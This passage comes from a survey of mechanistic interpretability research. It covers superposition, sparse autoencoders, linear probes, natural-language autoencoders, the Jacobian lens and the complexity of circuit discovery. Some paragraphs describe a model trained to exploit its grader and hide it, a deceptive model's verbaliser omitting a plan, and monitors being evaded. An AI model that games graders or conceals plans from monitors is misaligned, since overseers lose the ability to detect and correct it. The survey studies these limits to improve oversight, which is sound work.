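Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the mixed copier. A network that multiplies two numbers might mix them in a similar way, because

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight lines. Someone testing these neurons would find that they respond to both x and y, although the network has plenty of neurons for two numbers.

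There may also be features that are not directions. A network could, for example, use weak activation of a neuron to mean French and strong activation to mean German. Both languages would then share one direction, so no list of directions could separate them.

Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) separates superposition from composition, in which several neurons describe one thing together. Suppose a network has neurons for red, green, circle and square. A red circle activates two of them. Someone looking for neurons that represent whole objects might call the "red" neuron polysemantic because it responds to both red circles and red squares, although it has one clear meaning. Composition makes it easy to represent new combinations. The drawback is that no weighted sum of these four neurons is 1 for a red circle and 0 for the other three combinations, because the sums for a red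 circle and a green square must together equal those for a red square and a green circle.

An extreme code of this kind could use ten on/off neurons to number 1,024 unrelated items in binary. Each neuron would be on for 512 items that have only a binary digit in common. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept, as when someone without the concept of a mammal studies a neuron that responds to bats, whales and mice.

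These causes have different remedies. A rotation is enough to untangle the mixed copier. Untangling superposition requires a list of more directions than there are neurons, which sparse autoencoders try to learn. For the binary code, such a list might contain all 1,024 items without explaining how the network uses them.

### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only stores numbers and reproduces them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Computing this directly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When inputs were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons and 100 features approximated the absolute values of more than 40 of them.

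One of the network's methods looks a lot like a patch in spaghetti code. A neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its value on to the output for A with weight ½ and the output for B with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron holds ½, which gives the correct 1 for B and a small false ¼ for A. If A is 1, the neuron holds 2, which gives the correct 1 for A but a false 4 for B. A second neuron then pushes the output for B far below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Anyone who studied the second neuron alone would struggle to guess that it mostly corrects the first neuron's errors.

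A network can compute with far fewer features than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved this with a counting argument. Suppose a layer has to compute, for each of M chosen pairs of features, whether both are present. Its weights must encode which pairs were chosen, which takes at least on the order of M log M bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, and each holds a limited number of bits, so M can't be much larger than n²/log n. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit.

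For 10,000 neurons, again leaving out constant factors, the limit is about 11 million features, far fewer than the exponential number they can store. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduces designs for deep networks that do logic on about n^1.5 features per layer, or a million for 10,000 neurons.

The number of features a network computes can grow only about as fast as its number of parameters, so explaining all of them looks more feasible than the number of nearly perpendicular directions suggested. A model with ten times the parameters may have roughly ten times as many features to explain. We can't tell from this limit how close trained networks come to it, or how much effort each feature takes to explain.

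Training does find codes of this type, at least in small networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on logical formulas and looked at which weights were positive, negative or zero. A network detected that two inputs were both present by using a small group of neurons, each computing roughly ReLU(x + y − 1). Each pair of inputs had its own group, but the groups shared neurons, so single neurons looked impossible to interpret. Adler and colleagues could read the complete computation of several networks from the weights alone. When the formulas got too long for the groups to fit, accuracy fell sharply, and the networks didn't seem to have another method.

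### Would a larger network have more superposition or less?

The theory allows two opposite predictions about the effect of width, the number of neurons in a layer. A wider network could use its extra neurons to separate its features until each has its own neuron, or to represent features that a narrower network left out.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which suggests that superposition could disappear with scale. But in their experiments on equally important features, as long as features greatly outnumbered neurons, doubling the neurons doubled the number of features learned, so the crowding stayed the same. They left open whether superposition in real models would disappear, stay constant or increase with scale.

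If the number of features worth storing is fixed, a network that keeps growing will eventually have room for all of them without superposition. Prieto and colleagues observed this with 12 features. Networks with fewer than six neurons arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten used opposite pairs, and a network with 12 neurons gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Language, however, may always have more features worth storing. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only modest public profiles, including several members of Elhage's team, whose names probably make up less than a millionth of the training text.

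Guo and colleagues found both behaviours in one toy model, at different widths. Their data had 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest. Wider networks stored more features, and more per neuron, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Beyond that width, extra neurons only reduced interference. The critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that gives about 265 neurons, up to a constant factor, so networks just past the critical width still have far more features than neurons. If some features are rarer than others, the critical width is larger, because networks store the rare ones last.

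According to the formula, adding neurons moves a network towards separation. But if a more capable model represents more features at once, E rises and so does the critical width, which could cancel the benefit of the extra neurons. Nobody knows n or E for a real language model, so we can't use the formula to determine whether today's models are above or below the critical width.

If each feature had its own neuron, interpreting a network would mainly take less work, since a researcher could eventually read one neuron at a time. Packing in more features would mainly make it harder to find them all, because there would be more to look for and the rarest would be the easiest to miss. Researchers have since looked for both effects in trained models.

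### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition is part of the reason. They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others, and controlled superposition by adjusting weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights. With weak superposition, a network stored only the most frequent features, and how its loss fell with width depended on how common the missing features were. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, with some overlap, and its loss was inversely proportional to width over a wide range of feature frequencies.

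The second result follows from geometry. If an arrow has length 1, the squares of its components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random arrow's squared overlap with any other therefore averages 1/m. The squared error from interference shrinks at the same rate, so doubling the width halves it.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the model's last matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

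This is evidence that wider models have less interference, but only between tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the measurements don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They also don't show whether wider models use the extra room to separate features or to pack in more of them. The vocabulary stays about the same size however wide a model is, so a wider model has no new tokens to pack in, but the number of more abstract features in its middle layers could still grow. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the theory to how loss falls during training, but doesn't answer this question either.

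If the theory is right, superposition helps a network perform well, whereas Soares expected to find waste. In the toy model, networks of the same width had lower loss when superposition was stronger, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging it so that small models can match larger ones. This would increase capability without adding parameters, but it would probably also make the neurons harder to read. Liu and colleagues also observe that developers seem to have scaled models beyond 70 billion parameters more by adding depth than by adding width, and the argument from overlapping arrows doesn't apply to depth.

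## Sparse autoencoders and later tools for reading activations (2023–2026)

To read a layer with superposition, researchers need to know its features' directions, and for a real language model they have to find those directions themselves.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that allowed very few neurons, or even just one, to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but neurons could still be polysemantic. For example, a network might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and have to predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron comes on only in A, the network can give the correct word a probability of 1 in A, but must divide its probability equally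 among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on in both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and mixing the two situations lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and used a sparse autoencoder to look for the list afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

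A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text, record the activations at one place inside it, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation by adding up a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction in the space of activations, which the autoencoder learns during training.

For an activation x, the encoder gives every item i a strength

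fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. After training, most of these strengths are zero for any given x. The decoder multiplies each item's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant list c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active item, and λ sets its weight. The factor |dᵢ|, the length of the item's direction, prevents training from making the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

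The pentagon from the toy model shows what the penalty does. If the dictionary already holds the five correct directions, an activation of length 1 that points to 72 degrees has at least two exact descriptions. One uses only the item at 72 degrees, at strength 1, with a penalty of λ. The other uses the items at 0 and 144 degrees, at strength 1.618 each, with a penalty of 3.24λ. The single item has the lower loss, and it is the right answer as long as features rarely coincide. But if the features at 0 and 144 degrees are active together, using the item at 72 degrees still gives the lowest loss, even though that feature is absent.

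The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate strengths. If an item of length 1 should have strength 1, the loss is lowest at strength 1 − λ/2. Merging features can also lower the loss. If "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a red circle with both items adds a penalty of 2λ, while using a single "red circle" item of length 1 that points between them adds only 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary may therefore contain a "red circle" item even if the network represents only colour and shape. A popular later version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. This removes the understatement but still favours merging, because a merged item takes up one of the k places instead of two.

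At this point the dictionary is just a numbered list of directions. To label an item, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. To score the label, they give it to a language model along with new passages and ask the model to predict which passages activate the item. They can also raise or lower the item's strength while the original model runs and check whether the output changes as the label suggests.

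### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 items in detail. They argue that the typical item is interpretable, unlike the typical neuron.

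Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple method. Finding the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, and the language model certainly isn't doing it. A more powerful search might therefore find features in the activations that the model has no way of using. They also looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but did not find a satisfactory one.

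The method might still have failed on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, at a point halfway through its layers. They trained three dictionaries. Many items in the larger ones were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Items in dictionary | Share dead | Items that were ever active |
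|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On a typical token, fewer than 300 items were active, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some items were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to security holes in code, or to lying and power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these last items, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

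Up to 35% of the variance in the activations remained unexplained, at one point in one model. This figure doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the features account for, because a behaviour might depend mostly on the unexplained part. A list of features also doesn't show how the model computes them or what it does with them next. The method did save effort, because language models wrote the labels and researchers could describe far more features than anyone could study by hand, provided that the labels were right.

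### Reasons for doubt

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the labels on networks that can't predict text. They made these networks by replacing the weights of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, autoencoders trained on the random networks' activations still produced labels that scored about as well as labels for the trained models.

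A likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word similarly each time, so an item can track a single word reliably and a label that names the word will score well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random input, the scores dropped to about chance. However, the items in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those in random networks stayed simple. A good score therefore shows that the label predicts when the item is active, but not that the model learned anything interesting. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones, so this test becomes less informative with size. We can infer little from this about how much effort it takes to explain a larger model.

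Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn substantially different dictionaries of features, though they should learn the same features if they are finding the model's real ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. They paired up items from the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, far more than chance would produce. The dictionaries shared 42% of their items for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 items each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the items in any one of them appeared in none of the others, and some of these had excellent labels.

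The lower figure for Llama doesn't prove that larger models have less definite features, because its dictionary was also larger, and in Pythia enlarging the dictionary alone reduced the overlap. The type of autoencoder also made a difference, as those with the sparsity penalty described above agreed with each other more than the TopK ones did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items. On average, an item had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. That is more than Paulo and Belrose found, but the 2026 study used smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule. Most items reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable items mattered much less individually. Removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and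 to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable items responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

The unstable items also covered much the same region of the space in every run, although their individual directions changed. As with the plain and mixed copiers, the same information can lie along different axes, so such regions may have no correct list of features. The unstable items are active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but it would be wrong to ignore them, because a rare item can matter in a particular conversation even if it has little effect on average.

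Items often match their labels only roughly. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge item were almost all on references to the bridge, but that weaker ones included other landmarks and similar bridges. They found it harder to measure whether an item is active whenever its concept is present. Paulo and Belrose note that if a dictionary contains one item for words that start with L and another for "lion", the first may be inactive on "lion" even though its label applies.

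### Simple probes and Google DeepMind's change of course

Since nobody has the true list of features to check the dictionaries against, researchers began to ask whether the dictionaries were useful for other tasks. They usually compare them with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, with weights fitted to labelled examples. For instance, to build a probe for French, researchers collect activations from French and non-French text and find the w that best separates them.

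In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They compared a set of standard methods with a larger set that also included probes built from dictionary items. For each task, they picked the method from each set that did best on validation data and scored it on unseen examples. With plenty of data, they picked a dictionary probe from the larger set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and that set did slightly worse on average. Adding dictionary probes brought no consistent gain when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, dictionary probes also failed to beat a standard probe when some labels were wrong or when the test examples differed from the training ones.

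In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a similar result on a problem more relevant to safety. They tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak that were not in their training data. A probe using a single dictionary item couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 items could, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also got worse when they read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the variance missing from the reconstruction contained information about harmful intent.

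The team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward for interpretability, it should be easy to find tasks where they beat simpler methods, but few such tasks had turned up. Smith and colleagues still saw some use for the method. With a sparse autoencoder, they had found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart.

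That example points to a limit of comparing dictionaries with probes. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to collect examples of, whereas a dictionary may find something nobody was looking for. The fact that dictionaries did worse than probes at detecting harmful intent is good evidence that their items are imprecise, but weaker evidence that those items can't help find unknown problems.

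### The dispute over full understanding

A month later Dario Amodei published an essay that called for much more work on mechanistic interpretability. He was optimistic that an "MRI for AI", a scan that reveals a model's problems, could exist within five to ten years. He saw the work as urgent because AI was advancing so quickly that very powerful systems might arrive first.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a mind, in which countless weak connections produce behaviour that the parts don't have separately. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps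 a kilobyte, about a paragraph, so explaining the model this way would mean compressing it a billionfold. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. The compression would also tend to drop the unusual cases, where a system is most likely to do something dangerous.

Skeptics also point to a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed responsible. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of what the model did. The study is discouraging evidence about how much effort interpretation takes.

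Few people who hope to reverse-engineer a network expect the result to fit in a paragraph, which weakens the argument from compression. Olah imagined something as long as the Linux kernel. Engineers can look up how any part of the kernel works, even though the whole can't be explained in a paragraph. A kilobyte might be enough to explain one behaviour, even if explaining the whole model takes gigabytes. The argument about unusual cases is stronger, because it applies to any explanation that leaves something out, and every dictionary so far has left out a lot.

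Hendrycks and Hiscott would work from the top down, looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. The success of linear probes supports this approach. But a probe for harmful intent shows only that the information is present in the activations, not how the model arrived at it or whether the model will act on it.

In late 2025 a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the larger goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture, while a proper debugger can reveal all at once that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding should also carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works may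 notice when it is about to stop working.

The post cites circuits as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), each with 64 channels. The newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. But the comparison favours the newer work, because its circuits come from networks that OpenAI trained specially to be readable. The post also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

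A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of the detail, and no person can hold it all. Looking up only the relevant part wouldn't solve this, the commenter argued, because being sure of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that might overturn it. The commenter saw little difference between settling for good but uncertain explanations and taking the practical approach. Another commenter did see a difference, because a deeper understanding might hold up better against Yudkowsky's problem, that training against a detector favours whatever the detector misses.

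The two camps disagree more about how useful coverage would be than about effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that partial coverage is useful for safety. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for accepting tiny coverage for now, because researchers who fully understood a small model might learn how to understand a bigger one.

### Models that describe activations in words

A newer group of tools has a language model write the description, without using a dictionary. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about the conversation an activation came from. To train it, researchers start with a conversation for which they already know the answer, for example because an instruction tells the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. They record an activation from the conversation, insert it into the oracle's prompt in place of a word, and train the oracle to give the known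 answer.

The oracle learns only from cases where people know the answer, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed their scores by up to 10%. When they asked why a model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

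Their main proposal, the natural-language autoencoder, needs no questions or known answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few hundred words. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, except that ordinary language takes the place of the dictionary.

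The formula doesn't require the text to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early runs some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, after which the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

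The descriptions led to at least one discovery that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

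Descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall during training. A description might name a particular king when the text discusses his dynasty but never mentions him. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring words. Removing a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether an individual statement was true.

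All these checks test statements about the text, which a researcher could simply read. Statements about what the model is planning or suspects are more valuable but much harder to check. One method is to edit a description and convert the change back into an activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead.

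Another method is to check whether the descriptions change when they should. Opus 4.6 rarely wrote that it suspected a test, but on 10 of 16 test suites, descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of conversations. They did so in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. More realistic test prompts tended to make such mentions less common. This supports the general trend but doesn't show that any single description is right.

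A natural-language autoencoder describes one activation at a time and doesn't show which part of the activation led to which sentence of the description. It also doesn't show the steps of the model's computation. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe the activation at every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

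### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes less compute and doesn't use a second language model. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows which words an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Suppose we nudge the activation h at some layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, from which the model reads off its next word. For small nudges the change is proportional, and a matrix called the Jacobian records how much each final number moves when each earlier number rises a little. The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so Anthropic's researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later positions, to get a single matrix J for each layer. The lens is then

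word scores = U · norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the numbers and U is the model's own last matrix, which scores the words. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J. It works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, where the model uses different directions for the same things.

In one test the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. In another test they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". After they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model said it had thought of rugby.

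The lens can't read most of what is in the activations. About 25 word directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance, but some tasks depend heavily on them. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read and the remainder, and repeated the swapping experiment with each. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Removing the strongest word directions reduced the model's score to near zero on questions that require several steps of silent reasoning, but hardly affected its performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment detection.

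A model could therefore do a lot without the lens showing it, and the paper warns that a harmful behaviour might become automatic in the same way. The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and researchers don't know whether there is anything there to read. The lens has no single entry for "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads), because the phrase is several tokens long. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone.

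Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, whose commentary replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens picks up something significant, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into interpretations made after seeing the result.

### Can a stronger interpreter keep pace with a stronger model?

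A natural-language autoencoder seems to solve this problem automatically, since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. A more capable model therefore gets a more capable interpreter that already has the same concepts. People would still have to understand the descriptions, but understanding a description of a concept that has a name is much easier than finding that concept among the activations.

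The available figures don't settle whether this works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus is the most capable of these models. Its autoencoder reproduced less of the variance than the other two throughout training, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests. The three autoencoders had different amounts of training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the results are not a controlled comparison of scale. The paper on the Jacobian lens also leaves open how the readable part of a model changes with size.

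One obstacle is the amount of compute required. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Larger models need more because the method trains two additional models of about the same size. Another obstacle is that the verbaliser is a copy of the model, so if the model deceives people, the verbaliser might too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect the training to counteract this, because leaving something out of the description makes the reconstruction worse. But leaving out a plan that makes up only a small part of the activation worsens it very little, so the training does little to make the verbaliser mention such a plan. A verbaliser that writes better can also make a false description more convincing.

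In the most demanding check so far, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with a natural-language autoencoder could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much newer and more capable than the model it was examining. A future model that is stronger than any available investigator would have the advantage instead.

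## Proofs that finding and choosing explanations is hard (2024–2025)

To learn how a network produces and uses its activations, researchers look for circuits, often by removing parts of the network until only those that matter for a behaviour are left. Theorists have found that identifying the smallest circuit can take an impossible amount of computing, and that when one circuit passes every test, thousands of others may pass too.

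### Turning the search into a mathematical problem

Many cognitive scientists expect artificial networks to be easy to reverse-engineer because researchers can see and alter every part. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) tested this expectation mathematically in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. Their basic question is whether a network of ReLU neurons contains a set of at most u neurons that, with all the others removed, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input x. Such a set is called a sufficient circuit. A stricter version requires the same output on every possible input.

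They proved that both versions are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a quick method for solving it would lead to quick methods for all of them. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

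*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi et al., 2025) extended the analysis to other questions about circuits. In the table, "hard" means that a quick method would disprove the general belief about NP.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient circuit? | Hard | Harder still |
| What is the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | Hard | Hard |
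| What is the smallest set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | Hard | Hard |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron it can't lose? | Quick | Unknown |

The first question is harder when the circuit must work for all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. Checking it means showing that it doesn't fail on any input, and a network with 100 on/off input units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set often fail elsewhere.

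### Why the number of circuits proves nothing

A network with n removable parts has 2ⁿ possible sub-circuits, since we can keep or remove each part. Twenty parts give about a million sub-circuits, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

But plenty of easy problems have this many candidates. Suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to the score for the correct answer, whatever the other neurons do. To find the smallest circuit that reaches a target score, we sort the neurons by contribution and add them, largest first, until we reach the target. A laptop can do this for 300 neurons in an instant, even though there are 2³⁰⁰ subsets. The search can only be hard when a neuron's effect depends on other neurons, and even then there might be a fast method that nobody has found.

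Researchers use reductions to show that a quick method for solving a problem is very unlikely to exist. Here, a reduction translates a problem known to be NP-hard into a question about circuits, so a quick method for answering the circuit question would also solve the known problem. Adolfi and colleagues start one of their reductions from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know one another.

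Suppose the group has five people, A to E, and the pairs who know each other are AB, AC, BC, CD, DE and AE. We want to know whether any three people all know one another. A network for this question can have four layers:

- one input neuron, which holds 1
- five person neurons, which each copy the input
- six pair neurons, one for each pair who know each other, which compute ReLU(p + q − 1) from their two person neurons and so hold 1 only if both are present
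- one output neuron, which returns 1 if at least three pair neurons hold 1

The full network has 13 neurons and returns 1, and the problem is to decide whether it has a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. Such a circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three person neurons. Three person neurons can switch on three pair neurons only if the three people all know one another. A, B and C do, so their circuit returns 1. The circuit for C, D and E returns 0 because only two pair neurons switch on. A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons therefore exists exactly when the group includes three people who all know one another.

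For a group of k people, the same argument gives a circuit with k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. Building the network takes very little time, so a fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would also let us find cliques quickly.

The person neurons all have the value 1, so inspecting them one at a time doesn't show which to keep. Each is useful only in combination with the right others. Yet the network isn't tangled, since every neuron has an obvious meaning and the whole network just checks whether at least three pairs of people know each other. The smallest circuit can therefore be hard to find even in a network that is easy to understand. The proof concerns only the difficulty of finding that circuit, which doesn't depend on superposition or spaghetti code.

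The search is still hard in shallow networks, because the reduction never needs more than four layers. Looking only for small circuits helps, but not enough. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight neurons, and under a second widely held conjecture, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general.

### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues showed that even finding a slightly oversized circuit is hard. No quick method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, such as five. For a margin of five, their proof joins six copies of the difficult part of a network. If the answer has at most five surplus neurons, at least one copy has none, so the method has solved the original problem exactly. They also ruled out quick methods that let the user choose how close to the smallest size, in percentage terms,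 the circuit must be. This second result does not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier, more severe result about the smallest set of input values that settles a yes-or-no decision with a given probability. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no quick method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. For 10,000 inputs and α = ¼, that factor is 1,000.

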